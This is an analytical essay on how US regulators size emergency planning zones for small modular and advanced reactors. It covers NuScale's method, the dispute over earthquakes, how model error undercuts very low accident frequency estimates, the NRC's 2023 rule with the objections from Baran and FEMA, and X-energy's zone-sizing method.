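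For each remaining core-damage accident, a computer model such as MELCOR estimates how much radioactive material escapes and when. In this estimate, the applicant may take credit for emergency measures by the operators that go beyond their standard procedures. NuScale does not allow credit for these measures when estimating accident frequencies, because analysts have found it hard to estimate the operators' chance of success. That difficulty seems to apply equally to estimating the size of the release.

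A second program, MACCS, models how the release travels downwind, using weather records from the site. The applicant needs at least three years of records, runs each year separately, and uses the year that gives the highest dose. Each run simulates releases starting at every hour of the year. The calculation assumes that people neither leave nor take shelter, and the only reduction it applies is 30 percent for radiation from the ground.

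| Accidents | Exposure time | Dose limit outside the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Design-basis release | 96 hours | 1 rem in average weather, 5 rem at the 95th percentile |
| Core damage, containment intact | 96 hours | The same |
| Core damage, containment failed or bypassed | 24 hours | Based on the chance of 200 rem to the bone marrow |

The zone extends to the largest distance that any of these tests requires, but never ends inside the site boundary. NuScale keeps the exact form of the 200 rem test confidential, but publishes the result of a hypothetical example, a distance of about 0.03 miles (50 metres).

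At such short range, the wind swirling around the reactor building affects the dose. Within 500 metres, the applicant must use a model the NRC has accepted for this effect, or check the results against one. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also warned that within a mile of the plant, the timing, chemistry and physical behaviour of a release may matter more than distance.

The applicant also repeats the release and dose calculations with varied inputs for the most frequent accident of each kind. This step is unnecessary if no core-damage accident has passed the cut-off, so a design with very low estimated frequencies can skip the main analysis of how uncertain its releases and doses are. The applicant still reviews assumptions and possible omissions in the risk assessment, and evaluates defence in depth qualitatively. NuScale sets no numerical pass mark for either task.

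### The dispute over earthquakes

The longest technical argument was about earthquakes. NuScale designed its plant to shut down safely in ground motion of 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity. In the 2018 version of the method, an applicant could ignore earthquakes if the plant could withstand 1.67 times its design earthquake, or about 0.84 g. All other hazards had to pass a frequency test.

The NRC staff pointed out in March 2019 that every structure in NuScale's design would pass the strength test. If an applicant instead applied the frequency test to NuScale's estimates of core damage from earthquakes, it would have to include earthquakes. The commissioners had approved the strength test for certifying designs, not for sizing emergency zones.

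NuScale replied that estimates for very rare earthquakes are extrapolated from about 300 years of records. It also argued that an earthquake strong enough to damage the reactor would wreck the roads, bridges and communications that a local evacuation plan depends on, so a national response that took account of the damage would work better. Fukushima gives this argument some support, but damaged roads are a reason to have a plan that works without them, such as one for sheltering nursing-home residents where they are, rather than no plan.

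NuScale also argued from precedent that earthquake risk does not determine the size of the zone, since every large American plant has a ten-mile zone whatever the earthquake risk at its site. But the uniform zone gives people some protection in an earthquake without anyone having to calculate the risk. When a calculation sets the distance instead, leaving out earthquakes can make the zone smaller.

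In its 2020 revision, NuScale replaced the strength test with a cut-off of 10⁻⁵ per year for the frequency of the earthquake itself. The NRC staff objected that this left a "risk gap." Suppose an earthquake has a frequency of 9 × 10⁻⁶ per year and a one-in-ten chance of damaging the core. Core damage would then have a frequency of 9 × 10⁻⁷ per year, nine times the cut-off for other accidents, but the applicant could ignore it. The staff also found that NuScale's main support for 10⁻⁵, a study of one spent fuel pool, did not apply to an operating reactor.

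The approved version has a different earthquake threshold, which NuScale keeps confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether it closes the gap. The staff reviewed the threshold and limited the method to sites where the expected ground motion stays within NuScale's design limits and to plants as strong as NuScale assumed. The applicant must show that it meets these limits when it applies, and again for the finished plant before loading fuel. If the calculation includes an earthquake sequence, the applicant must also examine its effects on several modules, however low its frequency. These conditions improve on the 2018 version by tying the method to the actual site and building.

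### Other changes between 2015 and 2022

| Version | Reactors covered | Treatment of rare accidents |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | NuScale plant with twelve modules | Example leaves out two containment-bypass accidents as "not credible" |
| March 2018 | NuScale plants | Strength test for earthquakes, frequency test for other hazards |
| August 2020 | All advanced reactors | Cut-off of 10⁻⁵ per year for external events |
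| June 2022 | NuScale designs only | Uncertainty check near 10⁻⁷, separate earthquake threshold |

NuScale's *Methodology for Establishing the Technical Basis for Plume Exposure Emergency Planning Zones* (2015) relied partly on engineering judgment to decide which accidents were plausible. NuScale judged two example accidents that bypassed the containment not credible, and therefore irrelevant to the size of the zone. It calculated their effects anyway to illustrate the method, and found that core damage would take many hours and that doses would be well below 200 rem.

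The staff later asked NuScale to remove the word "credible" from the topical report. By 2019 NuScale had already removed similar wording about damage to the containment from its design application, to make clear that the analysis was uncertain. NuScale changed the report so that any loss of containment, whatever the cause, puts an accident in the more severe group.

In 2020 NuScale tried to extend the method to all advanced reactors, including those not cooled by water. The staff replied that core damage is not a useful measure for many such designs, and that some lack the traditional containment the method uses to sort accidents. NuScale withdrew the extension a month later (NuScale, 2021).

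The NRC staff's July 2021 comments also led to the uncertainty check near the cut-off. NuScale had not compared the uncertainty in its frequencies with the thresholds, although it had agreed in the previous round to address the issue. The staff wanted applicants to make up for the lack of operating procedures, operating experience and a finished plant to inspect. They suggested testing the most important assumptions and adding safeguards where the results were close to a cut-off. The approved version includes the check and a review of assumptions, but these only partly address the staff's concerns because the check covers the model's numerical inputs and not its structure.

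### What the approval covers

On 19 October 2022 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended that the NRC issue the staff's evaluation, which approved the method with eight conditions. The committee found the method technically adequate for NuScale plants and consistent with the 1978 report. NuScale's chief executive called the acceptance a "tremendous 'first'", according to World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning* (2022).

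The NRC had approved only a method for calculating a zone, so each applicant must still produce its own risk assessment, use local weather and earthquake data, and show that the plant has the features listed in the method. The committee expected the staff to examine the first application rigorously and planned to review it too. Several matters that could affect risk had been unfinished when the NRC approved the design in 2020, and the committee wanted their effects evaluated.

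NuScale sounds more certain of the result in its marketing. In *Emergency Planning Zone*, it claims that the method can give a site-boundary zone "for most sites in the U.S." and suggests building at retired coal plants, where more people may live nearby. NuScale's *Understanding Emergency Planning Zones* lists less need for sirens and dedicated alert systems as a benefit. Both claims may follow from the approved method. But an accident that the analysts had left out would do more harm if the plant were closer to more people and there were fewer ways to warn them.

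No site appears to have obtained a zone through the method. The obvious candidate was a plant in Idaho for the Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems, a group of local utilities, but the group and NuScale cancelled it in November 2023. In May 2025 the NRC approved a larger NuScale module, which produces 77 megawatts of electricity and 250 megawatts of heat. The method allows for variations on the original design, so it may well apply to the larger module, but that module has about 56 percent more thermal power than the original, so an applicant could not simply reuse the older doses and frequencies.

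### How far to trust a very low frequency

In its 2019 draft, NuScale wrote that a frequency of one in a billion years was orders of magnitude lower than the probability of civilisation-ending events such as meteor strikes. Astronomers can estimate the probability of a meteor strike by counting asteroids and craters, but there is no comparable record for NuScale modules because nobody has operated one. A hundred modules running for sixty years would provide 6,000 module-years of experience. Even if the true core damage frequency were one in 100,000 module-years, the chance of seeing an accident in that time would be only about 6 percent. Experience could therefore hardly distinguish that rate from one in three billion, and confidence in the lower figure has to come from the model.

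Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this is a problem. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the assumption that the argument behind the calculation is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made an arithmetical mistake. If the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the calculated probability, the calculation reveals little about the actual risk. In symbols, if X is the accident and A means that the argument is sound:

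P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here is an illustrative example, with invented numbers for the possible error. Suppose a model gives a core damage frequency of 3 in 10 billion per year, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong and that the true rate is 1 in 100,000. The expected rate is then

0.99 × (3 × 10⁻¹⁰) + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁷

or about 1 in 10 million. That is more than 300 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If engineers improved the design until the model gave a frequency of zero, the expected rate would fall by only 0.3 percent. The assumed rate of 1 in 100,000 is not especially gloomy either, as it is a fifth of the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for older reactors.

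Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Chance that the model is wrong | Expected rate if the true rate is then 10⁻⁶ | Expected rate if the true rate is then 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

These rates are for one module. A plant with twelve modules has twelve times the expected number of damaged cores. Because the modules share a design, an error in the model of one probably applies to all of them.

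Analysts can go wrong by leaving out an event altogether. In July 2020 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards concluded that a NuScale plant could operate without undue risk, but World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* lists unfinished matters, including the emergency cooling valves, an updated risk assessment and boron dilution. Boron in the cooling water absorbs neutrons and helps to keep the reactor shut down. Steam leaves most of it behind, so water that has boiled and condensed contains very little. If enough of this water flows into the core, the chain reaction could restart. It is to the review's credit that this problem came up, but the natural circulation that the design relies on for safety can itself create the hazard.

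Another common mistake is to treat failures as independent when they share a cause. A reactor might have three valves, any one of which can cool the core, and each might fail once in a thousand demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion demands. If 5 percent of each valve's failures come from a defect or maintenance error that affects all three, they fail together about once in 20,000 demands, or 50,000 times as often. NuScale's analysts do model common causes, but the share of failures due to them is hard to estimate for equipment with no operating history.

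The analysis may also get the physics wrong, which was the worry about the steam-generator tubes at Seabrook. An error like that changes the estimated frequency by a factor of hundreds or thousands, and checking the 95th percentile of the inputs will not reveal it.

### Replies to the argument from model error

A defender of NuScale can fairly object that the 1 percent is made up. A high enough assumed error rate would make any safe technology look dangerous, however well it was engineered. Anyone who proposes an error should have to say where it might be. The unfinished items from 2020 and the lack of operating experience, for example, are reasons to worry about errors of this kind, but they give less support for any particular number.

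The defender could also accept an expected rate of 10⁻⁷, which is still 150 times lower than the rate at which the 1978 task force expected people beyond ten miles to need protection. A plant with twelve modules would still be about twelve times below the task force's rate, and not every damaged core would cause a dangerous dose outside the fence. So the argument from model error does not show that NuScale needs a ten-mile zone. But the difference between a calculated 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰ matters little in practice, because the likelihood of a mistake may well be larger than both.

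NuScale can also cite margins in the method. The cut-off applies to core damage, not to the rarer case of a large release, and the applicant must always include the design-basis release, however unlikely core damage is. Including it protects against wrongly assuming that the core cannot melt, but not against a mistake about the containment, because that release assumes the containment holds.

Sensitivity studies help in a more limited way, by showing which assumptions the result depends on and where more testing would be worthwhile. But analysts can only vary the assumptions they have thought of. Ord and colleagues distinguish the failure of a whole argument from uncertainty about its parameters or its choice of model.

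Passive safety is a stronger reply. A design that needs no pumps, diesel generators or quick decisions by operators has fewer ways to fail, so the analyst has fewer failures to overlook. The loss of power that led to the Fukushima meltdowns, for example, should not have the same effect on a NuScale module. This is a good reason to think a serious error in the analysis is less likely than for a more complicated plant. But the chance of error must still be extremely low to justify relying on the published frequency. With a fallback rate of 1 in 100,000, it would have to be less than about 1 in 30,000 for the model's own figure to make up most of the combined estimate.

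The best reply to doubts about NuScale's estimates of accident frequency is that the releases would be small. Errors in those estimates don't change how much radioactive material is in the core, and a 160-megawatt module contains about a nineteenth as much as a 3,000-megawatt reactor. The small core is not enough by itself, since the NRC's pessimistic first calculation for Fukushima, scaled down to one NuScale module, still gives a dose of around 360 rem at half a mile. But a slow accident gives operators time to act, and the pool, building and pipes could all hold back much of the material.

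NuScale's 2015 example of the two bypass accidents is more useful evidence for a small zone than the design's estimated core damage frequency. But the example compared doses with 200 rem, which is far above the protective action guides, so people outside the fence could need protection in an accident that passes this test easily. If an applicant could show that doses at the fence stayed near 1 rem even when the containment failed, the accuracy of the frequency estimate would matter much less. The approved method does not require that calculation for accidents rare enough to be excluded, but an applicant could still do it and publish the result.

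## The 2023 rule that scales emergency planning to dose and likelihood

TVA and NuScale each had to persuade the NRC to accept its own method. While the agency was reviewing those methods, it was also writing a general rule, which took effect on 18 December 2023. The rule added a section to the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), 10 CFR 50.160, which lists the emergency preparations an operator must make. It also amended 10 CFR 50.33(g), which determines the size of the zone.

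### Who may use the rule

The NRC opened the rule to three kinds of facility:

- small modular reactors, defined as power reactors of up to 1,000 megawatts thermal per module;
- power reactors cooled by anything other than ordinary water, such as gas, liquid sodium or molten salt;
- new facilities that do not generate power, such as plants that make radioactive isotopes for medicine.

The rule is optional. An eligible applicant can still follow the older regulations, and an operator that already has a licence can switch by applying to amend it. Large light-water reactors, fuel plants and existing research reactors stay under the regulations they already had.

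A reactor does not have to be especially small to qualify. The 870-megawatt BWRX-300 that TVA plans to build at Clinch River is under the limit. NuScale's newer 250-megawatt modules are too, although a plant with twelve of them would produce as much heat as a large conventional reactor. Reactors with other coolants have no power limit. Eligibility is therefore a poor guide to how much radioactive material is on the site, and the rule relies almost entirely on the test for the zone.

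### Two conditions for a zone

Under the amended 50.33(g), the emergency planning zone is the area in which both of these conditions hold:

- The projected dose to a member of the public is more than 1 rem over 96 hours, "considering accident likelihood and source term, timing of the accident sequence, and meteorology."
- People need protective measures that are prompt and that someone has decided on in advance.

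The dose limit is the bottom of the protective action guide range, as it was in TVA's method. The source term and the weather determine how far from the plant a given accident would cause that dose. Likelihood helps determine which accidents the applicant has to consider.

The NRC's 2020 proposal referred to "a spectrum of credible accidents", and several commenters asked what "credible" meant. Dorman (2022) explains in *Final Rule*, the paper that sought the commissioners' approval of the rule, that the staff dropped the phrase because they already decide which accidents are credible when they review a reactor's safety analysis. They saw no need to define the word again for emergency planning. The new wording is clearer about what an applicant must consider, but it still has no frequency cut-off. Each applicant proposes its own, and the NRC judges it case by case. This avoids fixing a doubtful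 number in law, but it also means that the analysis used to show that a reactor is safe largely determines which accidents planners prepare for.

The staff added the condition about prompt measures after the comment period on the proposed rule. Because a zone requires both conditions, the addition can only make the zone smaller. Even if an accident might give people outside the fence more than 1 rem, the applicant could leave it out by showing that officials would have enough time to decide what to do after it began. If that were true of every such accident, the plant would need no zone.

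The NRC assumes that people need prompt, predetermined measures unless the applicant shows that accidents would develop slowly enough and that it could assess them and notify officials in time. The NRC's example of enough time is ten hours between the start of an accident and a major release. That figure comes from a 1988 rule on low-power testing, when accidents are also much less likely and less harmful than at full power, so it is weak evidence that ten hours is enough for a reactor running normally. Extra time also helps only if people know how to use it. At Fukushima, the explosion at Unit 1 came about eighteen hours after the first evacuation order, and hospitals still had no plan for such a large release.

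### Combining the accidents

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Performance-Based Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors, Non-Light-Water Reactors* (2023), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.242, describes one acceptable way to do the calculation. Applicants may propose others. In outline, the applicant:

1. selects accidents from the safety analysis, including severe ones, and considers outside hazards, accidents in several modules and every source of radioactive material on the site;
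2. estimates the release in each accident with a computer model such as MELCOR;
3. models how the release spreads, using either a range of local weather or conditions that are demonstrably pessimistic;
4. calculates the dose at different distances over 96 hours, assuming that nobody evacuates or takes shelter;
5. combines the results.

For design-basis accidents, the applicant can show how the dose falls with distance without considering how often the accidents happen. For more severe accidents, the applicant can weight each result by the accident's frequency, as in the earlier calculation of exceedance frequencies from the 1978 curves. The table shows this weighting for an invented reactor, at the plant fence.

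| Accident | Frequency per reactor-year | Chance of more than 1 rem at the fence | Frequency of more than 1 rem at the fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core melt, containment holds | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Core melt, containment fails late | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 60% | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Core melt, containment bypassed | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All core melts | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 39% | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Whether the zone could end at the fence depends on which 1978 figure the applicant compares these results with. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants the likelihood of exceeding 1 rem at the boundary to be "consistent with" the 1978 curves, but it sets no number. Those curves give a person ten miles away about a 30 percent chance of exceeding 1 rem if the core melts. The invented reactor fails that comparison, because the chance at its fence is 39 percent. But the 1978 figures also imply that people at ten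 miles would exceed 1 rem about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ times per reactor-year. The reactor easily passes when compared with that frequency, since people at its fence would exceed 1 rem about 175 times less often. The guide mentions both the conditional probabilities and the core-melt frequency behind them, so an applicant could argue for either comparison.

Leaving out accidents can matter even more. Suppose the applicant excludes the late containment failure because it begins twenty hours into the accident, which would give officials time to act, and excludes the bypass accident because its frequency is below 10⁻⁷ even at the top of the uncertainty range. Only the core melt with an intact containment is left, and the calculated chance of exceeding 1 rem at the fence drops from 39 percent to 5 percent, although the reactor is as dangerous as before.

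The guide has some protections against this. If an accident's average frequency is below the cut-off but the upper end of its uncertainty range is above it, the applicant should consider including the accident. Applicants should also keep a record of the accidents they screen out and use them to check for "cliff edge" effects, where a small change in an assumption produces a much worse result. If this guidance had applied to TVA's NuScale example, TVA would have had to look at the doses from the scenario that made up 99 percent of the core damage frequency, instead of leaving it out. The method as a whole should also provide about as much confidence as the three 1978 tests, including the one about life-threatening doses in the worst core melts. These are improvements, but the guide is not binding, and it does not specify how bad an excluded accident has to be before the zone must grow.

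Some facilities can avoid estimating how often accidents would happen. They may assume a single "maximum hypothetical accident" whose release is at least as large as that of any event that could happen there. If the dose at the fence is still below 1 rem, the accident's likelihood does not affect the result.

### What remains when the zone ends at the fence

A plant whose emergency planning zone ends at the site boundary has the same duties as a plant with no zone, except that it must describe the zone in its emergency plan.

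| Preparation | Zone ends at the fence | Zone extends past the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting, classifying and controlling an accident | Required | Required |
| Recommending protective action to off-site officials | Required | Required |
| Operator's own drills, and an initial exercise | Required | Required |
| Familiarising outside responders with the site | Required | Required |
| Checking hazards from nearby facilities | Required | Required |
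| State and local radiological plans | Not required | Required |
| Evacuation time estimate | Not required | Required |
| Public warning system | Not required | Required |
| Projections of off-site doses | Not required | Required |
| Exercises with off-site authorities | Not required | Required |
| FEMA's findings on the off-site plans | Not required | Required |

Some of these duties fit together awkwardly. At a plant with a site-boundary zone, the operator must still be able to tell county officials whether people should shelter or leave. It need not be able to project the doses those people would receive, although it must measure the release and the radiation in and around the plant. The officials need not have a radiological plan for carrying out the advice.

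The NRC calls its new approach "performance-based", meaning that it judges an operator more by results in drills than by the written plan. Operators must set performance objectives every quarter and keep the results for two years. One possible measure is the percentage of opportunities in which staff acted correctly, for example in classifying a simulated accident. This may well test an operator better than checking documents does, but when the zone ends at the fence, the required measurements cover only the operator's staff, so they cannot show whether a local fire service or nursing home is ready.

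The rule also lets applicants propose how often to hold emergency exercises, even if their planning zone extends beyond the site boundary. Large plants must hold an off-site exercise at least every two years.

Operators using the rule don't need a fifty-mile zone for contaminated food and water. Instead, they describe what federal, state and local authorities could do to keep contaminated products off the market. To show that authorities could act without a zone, the NRC cites their responses to contaminated spinach in 2006, contaminated eggs in 2010 and an outbreak of fungal meningitis in 2012. None of these involved radioactive material. The meningitis outbreak is a strange choice because it came from injected steroids, not food, and in the other two cases officials were reacting to people who had already fallen ill. The case for dropping the food zone is better than these examples suggest,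 because officials would know the source of contamination at once after a reactor accident, and federal teams now exist to measure radiation and advise on food. Officials could also tell farmers to put cows on stored feed before anyone had tested the milk.

### From staff papers to a final rule

In 2006 the NRC staff suggested a voluntary performance-based scheme for existing reactors. They studied it for years, then advised against it in 2014 because changing the rules for operating plants would take a lot of work and existing preparations were already adequate. The commissioners replied that the idea might suit small modular reactors.

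NRC staff identified emergency planning as a key issue for small reactors in March 2010, and in October 2011 they described a framework for smaller zones based on off-site dose. The Nuclear Energy Institute proposed a method in December 2013, which the NRC discussed with the industry but did not endorse. In 2015 the commissioners told the staff to write a rule.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2016 | Commissioners approve the plan for the rule |
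| April 2017 | Staff publish a draft of the technical and legal case |
| December 2019 | Commissioners approve the proposed rule for publication |
| May 2020 | NRC publishes the proposal |
| January 2022 | Staff send the final rule to the commissioners |
| 14 August 2023 | Commissioners vote to adopt the rule |
| 16 November 2023 | NRC publishes the rule |

The commissioners approved the proposal on 17 December 2019, the same day the NRC announced the Clinch River permit. The public then had 135 days to comment. Dorman counts 2,212 submissions, of which 2,087 were form letters, some with minor additions. The staff found 649 separate comments in them. Commenters included states, local governments, tribes, federal agencies, companies and advocacy groups.

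The estimated savings are modest. In the *Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule*, NRC staff compared the rule with taking no action, which would have left applicants to keep asking for exemptions. They estimated that the rule would save the industry and the NRC a net $7.98 million at a 7 percent discount rate, or $14.9 million at 3 percent. The estimates in the 2020 proposal were $5.89 million and $9.71 million. According to Dorman, the estimate rose because the staff no longer counted the cost of writing the rule, which the NRC had already paid, even though they added the cost of the extra risk analysis that applicants would need.

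A saving of this size would hardly affect the economics of a reactor programme. The better argument for the rule is that it makes licensing more predictable. A developer can now design a plant with the dose limit in mind, although some uncertainty remains because the rule sets no frequency cut-off. The rulemaking also opened the policy to public comment, while exemptions offer little opportunity for it.

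### Whether planning should depend on prevention

The most basic objection is that emergency planning exists for when prevention fails, so it should not shrink because engineers expect prevention to work. Jeff Baran, the commissioner who had questioned the Clinch River method, made this argument in separate views that the NRC printed with the 2020 proposal, which he called "a radical departure from more than 40 years of radiological emergency planning."

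Baran pointed out that an existing plant does not get a smaller zone when it adds another emergency diesel generator. The generator makes an accident less likely, but the people nearby remain as well prepared for one. He repeated the objection he had made at the Clinch River hearing, that a formula would replace judgment, and quoted the staff's own draft, which described emergency planning as "independent of accident probability."

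The value of keeping the layers independent is easy to see with a simple formula. Let f be the frequency of a serious release, L the harm it does if nobody has prepared, and e the fraction of that harm that planning prevents. The expected harm per year is then

H = f × L × (1 − e)

Suppose an analyst estimates f at 10⁻⁸ and concludes that planning is unnecessary, but the true value is 10⁻⁶. The expected harm is then a hundred times what the analyst thought. If planning would have prevented 80 percent of that harm, dropping the plan also makes the harm five times greater than it needed to be, so the same mistake weakens both layers of protection. The NuScale case showed that an estimate of a very low frequency can be off by a factor of a hundred.

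The best reply to Baran also follows from the formula. If L is small, people lose little without the plan, even if the estimate of f is badly wrong. The NRC mostly defends the rule this way. It calls the rule "consequence-oriented" and describes dose as the basis for deciding what to plan. It also found that its existing zones and planning areas for all types of nuclear facility depend on consequences, with likelihood as one of several further considerations. In its environmental review, the NRC reasoned that authorities would act at similar doses under the old and new rules, so the radiation dose to the public would be similar too.

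As at Clinch River, that reasoning covers only the accidents that an applicant includes. Baran was right that the rule allows an accident to be left out of the calculation entirely because it is improbable, and the final text did not change that. But he went too far in calling the method "purely risk-based", because a reactor whose worst accident stays below 1 rem at the fence would pass however likely that accident was. Reviewers can also consider the new condition about prompt measures, but only to reduce the zone.

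Baran proposed an alternative with three classes of reactor:

| Reactor | Zone |
|---|---|
| Small or non-light-water, up to 20 megawatts thermal | Site boundary, if the reactor meets the dose limit there |
| Small or non-light-water, above 20 megawatts | Two miles, if the reactor meets the dose limit there |
| Large light-water reactors, and any that fail the two-mile test | Ten miles |

Under Baran's proposal, a reactor above 20 megawatts could have had an emergency planning zone of less than two miles if the NRC, FEMA and the host state all agreed. The proposal would also have kept a planning zone for food contamination and the off-site exercises held every two years.

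The two-mile distance is also a judgment, and a developer with a very safe reactor could fairly complain that it could not get a smaller zone through analysis alone. But a two-mile zone is much less of a burden than the old one because it covers only 4 percent of the area. At Clinch River it would have contained 856 people. The county would keep a warning system, trained staff and a plan that it could try to extend. This requirement seems reasonable for a new design, at least until some reactors have operated for a while. It is harder to justify for a reactor that could not give anyone outside the fence a significant dose in any accident.

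### FEMA's objections and general disaster planning

FEMA had already objected to site-boundary zones in its July 2019 letter about small reactors. In a second letter that August, which Baran quoted, it rejected the NRC staff's finding that their approach would protect people as well as a ten-mile zone would, calling the finding "unsupported." FEMA also thought the size of a zone should reflect considerations such as public confidence, which dose calculations can't measure.

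FEMA's most practical objection was that officials can scale up an existing radiological plan when an accident turns out to be worse than expected, but that it is "unrealistic" to scale up plans that do not exist. The agency warned that responders might lack equipment and trained people. The 1978 report does not answer this objection, because it assumes there is a ten-mile plan to build on.

The NRC answered that authorities can protect people without a planning zone. Every state has an emergency management agency, and local authorities have all-hazards plans. Since the 1970s the federal government has also built national systems for coordinating disaster response. The NRC also noted that fuel plants, spent fuel stores and research reactors operate without the dedicated off-site plans that FEMA reviews for power reactors.

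General disaster planning would help, since police can close roads and shelters can open whatever the cause of an emergency. But deciding whether a nursing home should evacuate or stay indoors requires someone who can interpret a dose projection, and a county has little reason to train for that if nobody asks it to. The comparison with research reactors is convincing only if the new plant's releases would be similarly small.

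The NRC also supports its confidence in local officials by citing a 1987 provision, which rests on the same assumption as the "realism doctrine" it applied to Seabrook and Shoreham. At Seabrook, those officials would have had the utility's written plan for the area to follow. The NRC relies more heavily on the assumption around a plant with a site-boundary zone, where officials would have no such plan.

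The rule also weakens states' influence over licensing. An applicant for a plant whose emergency zone extends beyond the site boundary must submit the radiological plans of the state and local authorities inside the zone. If the zone ends at the site boundary, there are no such plans to submit, so a governor in Dukakis's position could not hold up the licence by withholding them. A state can still prepare under its own powers, but the NRC will not require it to, and the operator need only consider letting state officials join a drill.

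In November 2021 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended publishing the rule, but it wanted FEMA to stay involved in reviewing emergency plans wherever the zone ended. The staff replied a month later that the rule needed no change. FEMA keeps its general authority to help states and counties prepare for disasters, and the NRC offers them technical advice. But nobody outside the NRC is now required to check the off-site preparations before the plant can run. In 1997 the NRC staff had wanted to know whether other emergency agencies would accept smaller zones. Judging by its letters, FEMA had not accepted them when the NRC went ahead with the rule.

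### Designs that nobody has operated

When the NRC published its proposal in May 2020, it had not approved any new-generation small modular or non-light-water design, and it was reviewing only one small modular design. Baran thought such reactors might prove safer but wanted off-site planning in case they did not. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, has argued for years that developers have not shown their new designs to be as safe as they claim. He thinks regulators should see tests of full-scale prototypes before they relax protections such as emergency planning.

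The NRC acknowledges that new designs vary too much for it to evaluate all their accidents and releases in advance, so it based the rule on a general method and left the evidence to each applicant. The 1978 task force did the reverse, collecting dose calculations for 129 reactor units before choosing a distance. But an applicant does not get a smaller zone until the agency has reviewed the analysis for that design and site. A company can submit a preliminary analysis with its construction permit application, but it has to justify the zone again before the reactor operates.

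Lyman's demand for a prototype is most useful when the applicant argues that releases would be small or slow, because engineers can test those claims. They can heat fuel in a laboratory and measure how much radioactive material escapes, or switch off a test reactor's pumps and see whether it cools itself. If the applicant argues that accidents would be rare, a successful prototype would remove some doubts about the design but could not verify the estimated probability of an accident.

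Baran also returned to accidents in several modules at once, pointing out that two small reactors at the upper power limit could together produce more heat than some existing large ones, yet each might qualify for a site-boundary zone as if the other were not there. The NRC kept the limit per module but tells applicants in its guide to consider accidents involving several modules. If reviewers insist on this, it answers most of the objection. For transportable reactors, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted the guide to base the emergency plan on the largest number of modules that could ever be on the site, including spent ones. The staff did not make that change either.

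### Low frequency or small releases

The rule does not require an applicant to show how much of its case depends on accidents being rare and how much on releases being small. Calculating how far a smaller core alone would shrink the zone gives a rough idea. This calculation assumes that ten miles is right for a 3,000-megawatt-thermal reactor, that a smaller reactor would release the same fraction of its core's radioactive material, and that the 1.5-power rule holds.

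| Thermal power | Distance with the same dose as ten miles from the large reactor | Further cut in the fraction released to bring that dose to a quarter of a mile |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megawatts | 4.8 miles | 84 times |
| 250 megawatts | 1.9 miles | 21 times |
| 20 megawatts | 0.35 miles | 1.7 times |

These figures are only a guide, since nobody calculated the ten-mile distance precisely. But they suggest that size alone nearly justifies a site-boundary zone for a 20-megawatt reactor and a zone of about two miles for a 250-megawatt one. Baran's classes are fairly close to these distances. For the largest reactors that count as small under the rule, size alone would cut the distance only by about half.

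A designer could justify the rest in any of three ways. The designer might show that the fuel, the containment or a pool of water would hold back far more of the radioactive material than in a conventional plant. This is still an argument from small releases, the kind that counted under the 1978 tests. The designer might instead show that every large release would begin so late that officials could respond without a plan made in advance. Or the designer might leave out the large releases because they are too rare. All three arguments can produce the same zone boundary, but only the first means that people beyond it would be in little danger.

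Applicants will probably rely on these arguments in different proportions. An applicant for a medical isotope plant who uses a maximum hypothetical accident does not need to argue that accidents are unlikely. An applicant for a light-water reactor with a very low core damage frequency may rely heavily on that argument, because if the applicant used the cut-offs in TVA's or NuScale's method, they might exclude the worst containment failures from the calculation. For power reactors, the choice of accidents may often affect the size of the zone more than the dose limit does, although the dose limit is the most prominent number in the rule.

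None of this reasoning depends on a limit of 1,000 megawatts. The NRC had used the same figure, the thermal equivalent of 300 megawatts of electricity, to define small reactors when setting their annual fees. In 2018 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards observed that the NRC staff had given no technical basis for a power limit and that the method could apply to a reactor of any size. The NRC said it left out large light-water reactors because they already had their own rules and their owners had shown no clear interest in changing them.

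## The 2026 proposal to open the small-reactor rule to all reactors

In July 2026, less than three years after the small-reactor rule took effect, the NRC proposed opening it to all reactors by removing its power limit. By then, developers were writing their own methods for sizing a zone under the rule. X-energy, which is developing a small gas-cooled reactor, had assigned numbers to some of the judgments about likelihood that the NRC had left open.

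### X-energy's method for the Xe-100

The Xe-100 uses helium as its coolant and holds its uranium in small ceramic-coated particles. In March 2025 the chemical company Dow, working with X-energy, applied to the NRC to build four of the reactors at Seadrift, Texas. X-energy's *Plume Exposure Pathway Emergency Planning Zone Sizing Methodology* (2024) describes how an applicant would set the size of the emergency planning zone.

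The analyst groups accident sequences that challenge the plant in similar ways. A group stays in the calculation if the 95th percentile of its estimated frequency is at least 5 × 10⁻⁷ per plant-year. For each distance, the analyst then adds the frequencies of all accidents that would give someone there more than 1 rem, and does the same for 200 rem. The zone extends to the distance at which the 1-rem total falls below 10⁻⁵ per plant-year or the distance at which the 200-rem total falls below 10⁻⁶, whichever is farther.

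X-energy counts accidents for the whole plant, which avoids a weakness in the methods of TVA and NuScale, which apply their cut-offs to one reactor at a time. If each accident damages only one reactor, a cut-off of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for a four-reactor plant is equivalent to about 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor. That is close to the 10⁻⁷ that NuScale uses and TVA uses for containment failures.

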